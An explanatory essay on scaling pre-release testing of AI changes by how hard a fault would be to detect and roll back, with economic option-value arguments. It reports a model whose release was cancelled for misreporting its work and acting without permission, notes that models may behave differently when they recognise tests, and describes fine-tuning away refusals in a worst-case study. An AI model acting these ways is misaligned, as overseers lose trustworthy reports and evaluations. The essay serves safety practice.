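# Reversibility and Detectability as Grounds for Stronger Testing of AI Changes Before Release

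## Changes to AI systems and how they are released

Pre-deployment testing means gathering evidence about an AI system, or a change to one, before it reaches its intended users. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, which run the chatbots ChatGPT and Claude, change their systems many times a year, and each time somebody has to decide how much testing the change needs before release. If there is too little testing, a fault may reach millions of people at once. Requiring every change to pass the same tests as a new model would delay even urgent repairs.

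One way to decide how demanding the tests should be is to ask what would happen if the change were faulty. On this view, a change should get more demanding tests when the developer could not easily undo it, or when its harms would be hard to see in the data collected from the running system. The tests are meant to build assurance, which means justified confidence that the change is acceptably safe, together with the evidence for that confidence.

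### Kinds of change

A language model is at bottom a large set of numbers, its weights, and training fixes their values. Users never meet the weights alone. The developer adds written instructions, settings and serving software, and often connects the model to outside tools. A change is any alteration to a deployed system that can affect its behaviour, whichever of these parts it touches:

- Post-training, the stage that shapes how a model answers, produces new weights. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* give an example from October 2025, when the company trained GPT-5 Instant to recognise signs of distress more accurately.
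- The system prompt is a text that the developer places ahead of every conversation. OpenAI edited it in January 2026 to make GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational.
- Default settings govern such things as how long a model reasons before it answers. In March 2026, according to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, the company lowered the default effort in Claude Code, its programming tool, from high to medium.
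- Serving code is the software that runs the model on the company's machines. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) mentions new code, deployed that August, for selecting each next token (a word or piece of a word).
- Tools and permissions determine what a model can do outside the conversation. Since August 2026 ChatGPT Work, to which users hand over whole tasks, has been able to act on some websites where the user has signed in, as OpenAI's *ChatGPT — Release Notes* announced.
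- The form of release determines who gets the model and on what terms. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) opened a limited preview ahead of general release. In August 2025 the company had published two other models as open weights, which anyone may download and nobody can recall.

Experience with ordinary software suggests that even a slight edit to a prompt or a setting needs testing. *Canarying Releases*, a chapter in Google's guide to running online services, reports that releases of new programs or configuration trigger a majority of the company's incidents. Developers also make changes by accident. When OpenAI shortened two of ChatGPT's thinking-time settings in January 2026, it shortened a third by mistake, and restored it in February. A single update to a ChatGPT model often combines many small adjustments to training, which staff have tested one by one before testing the combination.

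### From evaluation to rollback

Suppose a developer has retrained a chat model to give shorter answers. The next steps vary between companies, but OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes one full sequence. OpenAI published it after withdrawing a GPT-4o update that flattered users and agreed with them too readily.

Staff first run offline evaluations, which test the new version on stored sets of questions. At OpenAI, these cover mathematics, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness. Because the questions stay the same, staff can measure small differences between the old version and the new one. OpenAI made a change much like the imagined one on October 29, 2026, when it updated GPT-6 Luna, the model behind free ChatGPT, to answer more briefly and flatter less. Infobae's *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos, pero cometió más errores* (2026),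 a news report in Spanish, gives the company's results on HealthBench, a set of health questions. The average answer shrank from 3,361 to 2,970 characters, about 12%, and the length-adjusted score fell from 50.4 to 48.2 out of 100. No single user could notice a two-point drop. But stored questions cannot expose a fault that none of them tests, and OpenAI treats the scores as a proxy for the model's usefulness.

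In expert spot checks, which OpenAI's staff informally call "vibe checks", people who know the model's intended behaviour well talk to it at length and judge whether it seems helpful and respectful. They may notice something that nobody has thought to measure, for instance that the shorter answers have become curt. But a few people can hold only a limited number of conversations, their judgments depend partly on taste, and a tester who is paying attention to tone may miss something else.

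A model has to meet a set standard on safety evaluations before launch. In May 2025, most of OpenAI's safety evaluations concerned harm that a malicious user could do directly, and others tested the model's answers in high-stakes conversations, such as those about suicide or health. OpenAI also checks whether its most capable models could cause severe harm, such as through cyberattacks or biological weapons, and arranges red teaming, in which people inside and outside the company attack the model to find its weaknesses. Because hostile prompts can bring out behaviour that ordinary users would almost never trigger, they are a poor guide to how often a fault will occur in ordinary use.

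An A/B test is the first stage at which ordinary users try the new version. The developer gives it to some users, keeps others on the old one and compares the two groups. OpenAI looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of usage. Users bring their own questions and purposes, which a stored set of questions can only approximate. However, the developer mainly learns what users like, and they may well prefer a shorter answer that leaves out a warning about a medicine.

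A canary release likewise starts with a small share of traffic. Google defines it as deploying a change to part of a service for a limited time and evaluating the result, with the rest of the service as the control. Google considers this a form of A/B testing because both methods compare two groups. *Canary Release* (2014), an article on Martin Fowler's software engineering website, recommends keeping the two separate. An A/B test is used to test a hypothesis about two variants and can take days to reach statistical significance, whereas engineers use a canary to catch regressions and want an answer within minutes or hours. OpenAI's small-scale test is closer to an A/B test because it looks at user preference. Anthropic said in 2025 that it routinely deploys to small canary groups, alongside running benchmarks, safety evaluations and spot checks.

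If a canary release sends 5% of traffic to a faulty version that fails on 20% of requests, it adds 0.20 × 0.05 = 0.01, or one percentage point, to the failure rate of the whole service. A full release would add 20 points. Such a small increase can be hard to distinguish from other errors, so Google advises engineers to compare the canary's error rate with the control's rather than rely on the total. This comparison works well for crashes and failed requests, but it doesn't detect wrong answers in fluent prose, because they count as successful requests in both groups.

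At full rollout, everyone has the change. Some performance defects appear only at this stage, under heavy load, and rare kinds of request start to arrive in larger numbers. The developer now depends on monitoring the system in use through automated signals, sampled review and user reports. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, sorts monitoring into six categories: functionality, operations, human factors, security, compliance and large-scale impacts. The distinctions matter because a dashboard of server errors can show whether the service is running but not whether its answers have become worse. Rao and colleagues count a system as deployed once it is in even partial working operation. By that definition, a canary release is already deployment for the people who receive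 it, although it is still a test for everyone else.

Monitoring is limited by its coverage, which is the share of use it can observe, and its recall, which is the share of observed failures it flags. Detectability is a broader term for how likely monitoring is to reveal a given failure, and how soon.

Once a developer knows of a fault, it may be able to roll back the change, which means returning users to the previous version. *Statement 36* of the Australian government's guidance to its agencies calls for automatic rollback after critical failures that the agency has defined in advance, and leaves other failures for people to analyse. In June 2025 OpenAI rolled back a version of its o4-mini model that was less than a week old because automated monitoring had detected a rise in content flags. Rollback availability describes whether a developer can roll back a change, and for what share of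 the copies in use. That share is zero for open weights that other people have already downloaded.

### How the process has changed since 2025

In May 2025 OpenAI used its tests for hallucination and deception more to track progress than to stop a launch, but it promised to make such behaviour grounds for stopping one. In September 2026 it stopped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Pearl (2026), in *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety*, relays a Wall Street Journal report that the model had become worse in two respects: it was not always honest about what it had and had not done, and it pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* quotes the company as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar". Worse results do not always stop a release, however. According to Infobae, the GPT-6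 Luna update went out a month later with higher factual error rates than the October 7 version on all six of OpenAI's measures, though with lower rates than the August model.

The sequence also now starts earlier and continues later. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes an alignment evaluation for GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of the cancelled model. This evaluation checks whether the model stays within the limits that people have set for it, and its results can block even internal use. After release, automated monitoring for misaligned behaviour covers all external use in which the model operates tools.

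OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) makes the largest addition. Staff take recent conversations from users who allow such use of their data, remove identifying details, and replace the old model's answer with one from the candidate model. They then search the new answers for undesired behaviour and count how often it occurs. Engineers of ordinary software use a similar technique, traffic teeing, in which they send a copy of live requests to a test system and discard its responses. OpenAI uses its count as a forecast, which it can check against real traffic after release.

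OpenAI tried the method on about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, tracking 20 kinds of undesired behaviour. The median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5, so if the true rate were 10 in 100,000, a typical estimate would be 15 or about 6.7. The worst forecasts were off by a factor of roughly ten. For behaviours whose frequency changed a lot between models, the forecasts were better than those from OpenAI's usual sets of difficult prompts.

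The method also reduces the problem that models often recognise artificial tests and may behave differently as a result. GPT-5.2 classed 5.4% of real traffic and 5.1% of simulated traffic as tests, compared with nearly 100% of the traditional test sets. Agents are harder to simulate, because replaying their actions on live systems could do damage. OpenAI therefore had another language model imitate the tools' responses. With enough information about the original setting, the imitations became almost indistinguishable from real responses. The method cannot measure behaviour that occurs less often than once in 200,000 messages, and OpenAI presents it as a complement to red teaming and other adversarial tests.

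In April 2026, Anthropic committed to running a broad set of evaluations on every change to Claude Code's system prompt. It also promised gradual rollouts and soak periods (a set time in limited use before wider release) for any change that might make the model less capable.

### Undoing the change and undoing the harm

A rollback restores the software but does not repair the harm the software has already done. Detection time runs from the release of a faulty change until someone responsible knows that it is faulty. Recovery time runs from then until the fault no longer reaches users. Remaining harm is any harm that persists after the developer has withdrawn the change everywhere.

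Claude Code offers a mild example. Anthropic believes that a fault in its product code in spring 2026 used up some subscribers' usage allowances faster than normal. Correcting the fault did not restore the allowances; Anthropic reset them separately for all subscribers on April 23, after resolving the last of that spring's faults. Any poor code that customers had accepted from the tool in the meantime would have stayed in their projects until somebody found it. Other harms have no such remedy. According to a footnote in Google's chapter, the chapter's calculation of what a canary saves covers lost availability and leaves out incidents such as data leaks. A user can retry a failed request, but nobody can make a leaked document private again, even if the canary reached only 5% of users.

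The reverse can happen too. Nobody can recall published weights, yet if the model proves harmless there is nothing to repair.

### What tests can find and what only use can show

Some changes are released with faults that a wider set of tests could have caught. In April 2026 Anthropic added an instruction to Claude Code's system prompt that capped the length of answers, after several weeks of internal testing had shown no regressions. Engineers later used a broader set of evaluations and removed lines from the prompt to see the effect of each, and one evaluation showed a 3% drop.

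Other failures appear only when people use the system. Rao and colleagues point out that most pre-deployment evaluations are run in controlled environments, that a model may respond differently to the same input at different times, and that real interactions vary in more ways than a test can reproduce. Users also adapt to a more capable model by making new requests, which are missing from archives of past conversations. OpenAI lists other reasons why old traffic can mislead, including new tools, world events and seasonal shifts. An effect that builds up over months of conversation with the same person will not appear in a test of single answers.

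Rare failures fall somewhere in between. A test could in principle produce a fault that occurs at random once in ten million conversations, but a run of one million conversations has only about a 10% chance of containing even one case. A service that handles a hundred million would have about ten. Red teamers might still find the fault sooner if they have some idea of what to look for.

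## Why slow rollback and late detection justify more testing

Every test takes staff time and computing power, and it postpones whatever good the change would do. Whether a test is worth that price depends on how much harm it can prevent. A developer can estimate the harm, at least roughly, from five quantities:

Expected loss = p × (h × (Td + Tr) + R)

Here p is the probability that the change is faulty, and h is the harm a faulty version does each day it is live. Td is the detection time and Tr is the recovery time, both in days, so a fault reaches users for Td + Tr days. R is the remaining harm. The developer has to express h and R in the same unit as the cost of testing, which is easy for lost subscriptions and much harder for bad medical advice.

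No test catches every fault. If a test catches a fault with probability s, and the developer then repairs or drops the change, the test prevents on average s times the expected loss. The test is worth running when that amount exceeds the expense of running it plus any loss from delaying the release.

Consider two changes that differ only in how long a fault would last. Each has a 2% chance of being faulty, a fault in either would do 100 units of harm a day until it was rolled back, with no lasting effects afterward, and the available test catches half of all faults. With the first change, the developer would notice a fault and roll it back within 0.2 days. The expected loss is 0.02 × 100 × 0.2 = 0.4 units, so the test is worth at most 0.2 units. With the second change, noticing and undoing a fault would take 40 days, so the expected loss is 80 units and the test is worth up to 40. The test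 is worth 200 times as much for the second change because a fault would last 200 times as long.

The value of extra testing differs by the same ratio. If a second, more expensive test would raise the share of faults caught from 50% to 60%, it would be worth 0.04 units for the first change and 8 for the second.

Suppose that a fault in either change would also do 10,000 units of harm that no rollback can repair, for instance by exposing confidential documents as soon as the change goes live. The original test is then worth about 100 units for the first change and 140 for the second. Rollback speed now makes little difference, and even a developer who can roll back within hours has good reason to test thoroughly. A fast rollback does, however, limit lasting harm that builds up day by day. If each day adds another 50 units of such harm, the effect is the same as raising h from 100 to 150.

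Tests can also raise false alarms. Suppose the test wrongly flags 5% of sound changes, and each false alarm causes a loss of 10 units through investigation and delay. Since 98% of changes are sound, the average loss per change is 0.98 × 0.05 × 10 = 0.49 units. This exceeds the test's value for the first change when R is zero, but it makes little difference for the second.

### Detection and rollback together

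The detection and rollback times add up, so either can make the loss large. The table shows the most the original test is worth when R is zero.

| Detection time | Recovery time | Value of the test |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 days | 0.1 days | 0.2 units |
| 0.1 days | 39.9 days | 40 units |
| 39.9 days | 0.1 days | 40 units |
| 39.9 days | 39.9 days | 79.8 units |

In the third row, the rollback takes less than two and a half hours, but nobody has a reason to start it for almost 40 days. A similar delay can happen even with a setting, which is about the easiest part of a system to put back. OpenAI shortened a ChatGPT thinking-time setting by mistake in January 2026 and didn't restore it until February.

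Some faults are never detected. Suppose monitoring reveals only a quarter of the faults of a certain kind, the developer removes these within 0.2 days, and the rest stay live until the model retires after 200 days. The average fault then lasts about 150 days, and the test is worth 150 units. Instant rollback would shorten that average by only 0.025 days, because three quarters of the faults never lead to a rollback.

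Late detection can also slow the rollback, because by then the developer may have built other changes on top of the faulty one, and customers may have adapted their own software to it.

### The value of keeping options open

Economists worked out in the 1970s why an irreversible step calls for extra caution. Their examples involved land that could not return to its natural state once built on. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, showed that uncertainty about environmental costs can reduce the net benefit of an activity, and concluded that an efficient policy in such cases will generally restrict the activity somewhat.

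*Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) restates the argument with two periods. In each period, a decision maker chooses whether to preserve a tract of land or develop it. Development is permanent, so developing in the first period also settles the choice for the second. The benefits in the second period are uncertain at first, but the decision maker learns them when that period begins.

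Suppose that in the second period preservation brings nothing, while development brings either a gain of 60 or a loss of 40, with equal probability. An owner who considers only the average expects 10 from the second period whether building starts now or later, and will build now for even a tiny first-period advantage. But an owner who waits can learn the outcome first and choose to build only if it is a gain, and so can expect half of 60, or 30. Building now therefore makes sense only if it brings more than 20 extra in the first period.

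That difference of 20 is the option value. If B0 and B1 are the second-period benefits of preserving and developing, and E stands for the average over all possible outcomes, then:

Option value = E[max(B0, B1)] − max(E[B0], E[B1])

The first term is the owner's expected gain from choosing after the facts are known, and the second is the expected gain from choosing beforehand. The first is never smaller than the second, so the option value is never negative. Fisher points out that this result does not depend on risk aversion, which is a willingness to give up some of the average gain to avoid a gamble.

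Henry (1974) reached a similar result in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, using the case of a ring road around Paris that threatened public forests. Planners who replace uncertain quantities with their averages will make irreversible decisions too often, even if they are indifferent to risk.

The land example also shows why reversibility and detectability belong together. If the owner could demolish the building at no cost, the second period would be worth 30 whether or not building had started, and there would be no special reason to wait. But if the owner never found out whether the building was making or losing money, the power to demolish it would be worth nothing, because the owner would leave it standing for its average gain of 10. Fisher makes the general point that the option to postpone and the information gained by waiting each have value only because the decision maker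 has the other. Similarly, a developer with poor monitoring may never learn that a change has gone wrong, and one who cannot roll it back is no longer free to act on that knowledge.

The argument justifies waiting only if the developer learns something by waiting. A developer who holds a change back for a month without testing it has lost that month and may know no more than before. An OECD chapter lists the opportunity to learn as a third condition, alongside uncertainty and irreversibility. Bernanke (1980), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*, gives the corresponding rule for business investment: a firm should commit to a project only when deferring it costs more than the expected value of what the firm would learn by waiting. Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, found that the option value cannot exceed the value of information in the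 decision as a whole, so irreversibility can justify expensive tests only up to a limit.

### Decisions that are easy to correct

David Collingridge's *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) considers whole technologies rather than single investments. It begins with what he called the dilemma of control, which Croy (1996) sets out step by step in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*. While a technology is new, people can change it easily but cannot foresee its harms. By the time the harms are apparent, changing it has become slow and expensive. In 1908, for example, car designs would have been easy to alter, but nobody could have predicted the problems with air pollution and leaded petrol. When those problems became obvious, other technologies had already come to depend on the car.

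Collingridge did not believe that better prediction would resolve the dilemma. He advised people to prefer "corrigible" decisions, in which mistakes can be discovered quickly and cheaply, do little damage, and can be put right quickly and at little expense. Most of the terms in the expected-loss formula have a counterpart in these criteria. Collingridge also counted the cost of monitoring and the cost of applying a remedy, which he called the control cost. Genus and Stirling explain in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* that he recommended options with low fixed costs when nobody knows the control cost in advance, because less money is lost if the decision proves wrong. His examples of technologies that were hard to correct included nuclear power and the US space shuttle, which needed long lead times, large amounts of capital and specialised infrastructure.

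This is a reason to make changes easier to correct, which is different from testing them more. In the example with R at zero, better monitoring and faster rollback could shorten the life of a fault from 40 days to 0.2. This would reduce the expected loss from 80 units to 0.4, a saving of 79.6, about twice what the test can save. The test would then be worth only 0.2 units. The same tools would also be useful for later releases. A developer who can make a change easy to correct with reasonable effort should therefore usually do so first, and keep the most demanding tests for changes that remain hard to undo or monitor.

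Croy objects that Collingridge's advice requires predictions that Collingridge thought impossible. Monitoring and correction cost money, and nobody can decide how much to spend on them without some idea of how frequent and severe the mistakes will be. Even if some mistakes are inevitable, they may be rare or trivial. In 1908 people could not have estimated the cost of monitoring air pollution from cars, because they lacked both the foresight and the instruments. Croy adds that when a problem is urgent, as in the search for a cure for AIDS, a less flexible course may be as reasonable or better.

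The objection applies to the formula too, since a developer who cannot estimate p or h cannot calculate the expected loss, but developers are seldom completely ignorant of these values. Croy observes that the consequences of the electric car in 1990 were much easier to forecast than those of the car in 1908, and that people can make reliable predictions about many technologies to some degree. The developer of a deployed AI system usually has records of earlier changes and their faults. Even if its estimate of p is wrong by a factor of three in either direction, the test in the example is worth between about 13 and 120 units for the slow change and between about 0.07 and 0.6 for the fast one, so the ranges do not overlap. The records are a weaker guide to an entirely new kind of change, such as giving a model a tool that no earlier model has had.

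### The cost of waiting

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein brought the economists' argument into the debate about precaution in regulation. *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006) proposes that regulators who face an irreversible harm of unknown size and likelihood should buy an "option" to prevent it later. *Irreparability as Irreversibility* (Sunstein, 2018) describes this as paying a premium to freeze the status quo and preserve flexibility while new information comes in. The most common objection to demanding tests is that delay also does harm. The status quo may be harming people whom the change would help, and some of their losses may also be permanent. The OECD chapter notes that the costs of a policy can be as irreversible as the loss of the benefits it protects.

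Delaying the update that trained GPT-5 Instant to recognise signs of distress more accurately could have caused harm. If the update worked, each extra week of testing meant another week of worse answers for people in distress, and releasing it later could not undo the consequences for them.

The formula can account for the objection because the harm caused by delay counts against the test. Suppose the slow change in the example is an urgent repair that would prevent 100 units of harm a day if it is sound. It has a 98% chance of being sound, so a day's delay allows 98 units of harm on average. Since the test is worth at most 40 units, it can justify a delay of only about ten hours, even if running it requires no other resources. If the change were a minor improvement worth one unit a day, the same reasoning would allow about 41 days. The delay is harder to justify if the test also holds up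 other changes in the queue. Urgency therefore affects how much testing a change should get, but of two equally urgent changes, the one that is harder to detect or undo still deserves more.

A second reply is that a delay is usually easier to reverse than a release. The developer can still release a delayed change next week, but nobody can recall published weights. However, *Adding important nuances to preserve option value arguments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that postponing a beneficial action often loses significant value and sometimes means missing the opportunity entirely. For example, if a system is already under attack, a repair released after the attack ends protects nobody from it.

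A developer can often avoid choosing between speed and thorough testing by releasing an urgent repair in a reversible form, after a short initial test and with close monitoring. If a recent change caused the urgent fault, the developer may be able to restore the previous version and test the repair without hurry. The conflict is hardest to avoid when a change is both urgent and impossible to undo. The developer then has to compare the permanent losses that releasing the change could cause with those that delaying it could cause.

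### Learning from limited use

In Fisher's version of the model, information arrives over time, whether or not anyone has developed the land. But much of what AI developers know about their systems comes from the systems' use. Croy argues similarly that schools may have to introduce a computer system, at least partially, to discover its consequences. He recommends introducing such systems slowly and monitoring them from an early stage. By monitoring he means, in Collingridge's phrase, continuous "scrutiny of a decision's real consequences with the aim of finding error". On this view, a developer who keeps testing in private may be delaying the most useful evidence.

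A small release can prevent much more harm than it causes. Suppose a change's faults are easy to see, but the change would take 40 days to undo once every customer had adapted to it. The developer gives it to 5% of users for ten days. A fault would do 5 units of harm a day in this group, so with a 2% chance of a fault, the expected harm of the trial is 0.02 × 5 × 10 = 1 unit. If the trial reveals half of all faults and the small group can switch back quickly, it prevents nearly as much harm as the test that saved 40 units.

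Releasing a change to a small group first can replace some testing when the change is easy to monitor and easy to withdraw from that group. A fault that takes 40 days to notice in the full traffic may take even longer to notice in a twentieth of it. Publishing weights to a small group offers little protection, because any member can pass on a copy. Developers need more evidence before release for changes that are hard to monitor or withdraw, even though that evidence is less realistic than evidence from actual use.

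### When the prospect of learning favours speed

Expecting to know more later does not always justify more caution now. Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000) studied the consumption of a good that may cause future damage, where scientific progress gradually reveals how severe the damage will be. They found that expected progress leads to earlier prevention only if a quantity called prudence is more than twice absolute risk aversion.

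Both quantities come from a utility function u, which describes a person's well-being at consumption level c. Absolute risk aversion, −u″/u′, measures how much a person dislikes a small gamble. Prudence, −u‴/u″, measures how strongly a person prepares when the future becomes more uncertain. In one widely used family of utility functions, risk aversion is γ/c and prudence is (γ + 1)/c, where γ is a constant. Prudence then exceeds twice risk aversion only if γ is less than 1. For people with a higher γ, the prospect of learning does not lead to earlier prevention. This can happen for an intuitive reason, which is that people may feel able to accept more risk today if better information will soon let them adjust.

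Later work suggests the exception is narrower. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* reports that the irreversibility effect, the tendency of uncertainty and learning to favour flexible choices, holds more widely than economists had generally thought. The effect holds if information becomes more valuable as flexibility increases, but fails when people are very unwilling to shift consumption from one period to another.

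That last condition is plausible for many AI releases, because news of a fault is more useful to a developer who can roll back than to one who cannot. Fisher's model has only two options in each period, preserve or develop, and Hanemann found that some of the conclusions change when development can take any value in between. Publishing weights resembles the all-or-nothing case, whereas a developer can limit a canary release to 1%, 5% or 20% of traffic. The case for extra caution is therefore clearest for releases that cannot be made partially.

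These results do not affect the worked example's comparison of the two changes, which assumes that the developer cares only about average losses. They do matter to a developer that plans to release now because it expects to learn quickly. That plan can be reasonable if Td and Tr are both short, but expecting to learn quickly does not justify less testing if the developer cannot act on what it learns.

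### Simplifications in the formula

The formula uses a constant daily harm, but harm may accelerate. For example, if other developers copy a faulty component into their own products, each day can add more victims than the last. Suppose a fault does 100 units of harm on the first day and 10% more on each following day. After 40 days the total is about 44,000 units instead of 4,000, and the test in the example is worth about 440 units instead of 40. For a fault that lasts 0.2 days, the two totals are almost the same. Accelerating harm therefore strengthens the case for testing changes that are slow to detect or undo. It also makes average detection times misleading, because a few very long cases may cause most of the harm. Harm can also slow down if users notice the fault and work around it.

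Averages can also be a poor guide to extreme losses when the probabilities are unknown. Sunstein's 2006 article proposes a separate precautionary principle for catastrophic risks, partly because people fail to appreciate the expected value of truly catastrophic losses and partly because regulators sometimes cannot assign probabilities at all. If p is a guess and R is enormous, their product is large but uninformative, and small differences in the guess can reverse the decision.

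A change can also have several possible faults, each with its own probability, daily harm and detection time. The developer should calculate the value of a test for each fault and add up the results. Separate calculations matter because faults that monitoring misses are often hard to find in tests too. If the test catches only 5% of such faults instead of 50%, its value for the slow change falls from 40 units to 4. That is still 20 times its value for the fast change, but the developer may gain more from looking for a different test than from running the same one longer.

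Finally, the people who pay for the test are often not the people who suffer the harm. If users bear nine tenths of the loss, a developer who considers only its own share will value the test for the slow change at 4 units, when it is worth 40 to everyone. The developer will then skip a test that costs 10 units, even if it estimates every quantity in the formula correctly.

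## Whether a change can be rolled back

A developer can recover quickly only if it can restore the old version. Whether it can varies from one change to the next, and rollback is often only partly possible. A developer may be able to restore the old version for its own users but not for a partner company's customers, or only during the first month after release.

Early work on withdrawing AI models treated it as part of incident response. In *Deployment Corrections*, O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023) divided the process into preparation, monitoring and analysis, execution, and recovery and follow-up. They listed possible harm to the company as one disincentive to correcting a deployed model, which is a reason to agree on the grounds for a rollback before release. A follow-up, *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024), also lists milder corrections, such as restricting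 certain users, limiting how often people can use the model, or disabling a feature. The most severe correction is shutting the model down. A developer can usually do this with a hosted model even when there is no earlier version to restore, but its customers then have no service.

### What a rollback requires

A developer can roll back a change only if the old version still exists. The developer needs a record of the exact combination of weights, prompt, settings, code and tools that was in use, because restoring last month's weights under this month's prompt gives users a version that nobody has tested. The old version must also still be fit for use. If the change closed a security hole, rolling it back reopens the hole.

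The developer also needs hardware to run the old version. During a canary release, most machines still run it, so rolling back mainly means redirecting traffic to them. After full rollout, the developer will probably want to use any spare machines for something else. Suppose the new version serves twice as many users per machine, and the developer reassigns half of the machines. The old version can then serve only half of the users. To avoid this, the developer can reserve the extra machines for a fixed period after release, at the cost of renting them.

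Stored data can complicate a rollback even when the old version is ready to run. Many chatbots keep memories about their users, and if the new version saves these in a new format, the old version may not be able to read them. If it can read them, it may repeat the new version's errors by relying on any false memories that version recorded. The restored model will also continue conversations that contain the faulty model's answers. Engineers can save a copy of the data before release and have the new version write both formats for a while. They also have to check which other components now depend on the new version, such as a search tool that only the new model can operate.

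Finally, someone has to test the rollback. If a rollback has five independent requirements and each has a 95% chance of being in place, the chance that all five are in place is only about 77%. In a rehearsal, staff restore the old version for a small share of traffic and time it. They may discover that a file is missing, or that the only person with permission to order a rollback is unavailable. A rehearsal from last year is weak evidence that a rollback will work on a system that has since gained memory or new tools.

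### When people depend on a version

On August 7, 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5 in ChatGPT and removed the option to choose older models, including GPT-4o. According to Engadget's *OpenAI brings GPT-4o back online after users melt down*, some users complained about the new model's writing, and others grieved for a model they had considered a friend. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* quotes a Reddit post with 10,000 upvotes whose author said GPT-4o had helped them through anxiety and depression.

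Within days, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that Plus subscribers could choose GPT-4o again. He admitted that the company had "underestimated" how much some people valued the model's qualities. VentureBeat reported soon afterwards that all paying users had it back by default, and that Altman had promised "plenty of notice" before any future removal. Platformer called the reaction the largest user backlash in OpenAI's history. Upvotes and angry posts don't measure the share of users who felt this way, but enough users complained to change the company's decision.

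OpenAI could restore GPT-4o quickly because it still had the model and enough hardware to serve it to paying users. It had misjudged how much people relied on the model, and the same kind of reliance could obstruct a rollback. That spring, OpenAI had withdrawn an update that made GPT-4o flatter users. If a similar fault went unnoticed for months, many users might come to like the flattery, and some might depend on it emotionally. The developer could still restore the old version, but doing so would cause distress, probably more the longer the fault had been live.

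If a developer promises notice before withdrawing a model, people are protected from losing a familiar model overnight, but the developer cannot withdraw a dangerous version at once without breaking the promise. The promise therefore needs an exception for serious faults.

### From hosted prompts to open weights

Rollback is easiest when the developer runs every copy itself. A system prompt or a setting takes almost no space, so the developer can keep every earlier version and restore one without extra machines. The developer has the same control over weights it hosts, but restoring an earlier version of them requires the hardware described above.

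Many developers sell their models through other companies' clouds as well as directly. Anthropic, for example, offers Claude through Amazon and Google. The cloud company may have its own release schedule, and its customers may have chosen to stay on a fixed version. Before release, the developer should know whether it can withdraw a version from the cloud service on its own or has to ask the cloud company, and how quickly that company has agreed to act.

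A change is harder to roll back in models that customers have fine-tuned, meaning trained further on a smaller set of examples, such as a law firm's own documents. A fine-tuned model has its own weights, which may carry over a fault from the base model. Restoring the old base model does not repair them. Someone has to repeat the fine-tuning on the old base model and test the result, which is impossible if the customer has deleted the examples.

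With software on phones, cars or other devices, the developer can offer the old version, but each device has to connect and install it. A small group of devices that never do so can account for most of the harm. Suppose 95% of devices return to the old version within two days, and the other 5% keep the faulty one for a year. Devices then have the fault for about 20 days on average, and roughly 18 of those days come from the 5%, which a developer would miss by reporting only how fast a typical device updates.

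The table orders the forms of release by how much the developer can still change. The shares depend on who controls the copies, so a contract or a technical lock can alter them.

| Form of release | Share of copies the developer can still change | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted prompt or setting | All | Other components that depend on the new version |
| Hosted weights | All | Hardware for the old version |
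| Same model in other companies' clouds | All, if the partners cooperate | Partners' schedules and customers' fixed versions |
| Customers' fine-tuned versions | All that the developer hosts, but each needs retraining; none that customers hold themselves | Missing training examples, repeated testing |
| Software on devices | Those that connect and accept the update | Offline devices and owners who decline |
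| Open weights | None of the copies already downloaded | No control over the copies |

### Open weights

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts two OpenAI releases. The company could withdraw the GPT-4o update that made the model flatter users, but it could not have recalled gpt-oss-120b, the larger of its two open-weight models from August 2025. At the time of writing, users were downloading gpt-oss-120b more than three million times a month from Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models. Deleting a model from the site does not affect the copies people already have.

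A developer can publish a corrected version, but *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) points out that the correction works only if other developers choose to adopt it. Many will adopt it if the fault is a nuisance, such as bad arithmetic. But if the fault is that the model helps with cyberattacks, the people who would use it for attacks are the least likely to update.

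The developer also can no longer see how people use the model, so both grounds for stronger testing apply. Watermarks in the weights, and statistical methods that infer which model another was derived from, may help researchers trace copies. Tse and colleagues note that people can defeat these methods with some effort, and tracing a copy does not remove it.

In the worked example, the test was worth 40 units when a fault would last 40 days. If people kept using faulty open weights for two years, the test would be worth 730. Tse and colleagues similarly conclude that a capability that would be acceptable in a hosted model may be too dangerous to release in an open-weight one. They also recommend new tests whenever the form of release changes. By this rule, a developer that has hosted a model for a year without trouble must test it again before publishing its weights, because some of the safeguards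 that prevented trouble, such as filters and account bans, will no longer work.

### Testing gpt-oss before release

OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss are the most fully documented example of testing before a release that nobody could undo. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) says that an assessment of open weights should include the ways a malicious party could feasibly modify them. The company asked whether attackers could fine-tune the larger model to reach "High" capability in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity, and whether releasing it would significantly advance the biological capabilities of open models. Under OpenAI's rules for severe risks, a model reaches High in biology if it gives novices meaningful help, beyond what they could get elsewhere, to create known biological threats.

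*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI staff simulated an attack on an open-weight model. They assumed an attacker with strong technical skills, data on the dangerous subject and millions of dollars for computing, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch. They first used reinforcement learning, which rewards desired answers, to train the model to comply with unsafe requests. Afterward it refused almost none of them and kept its general abilities.

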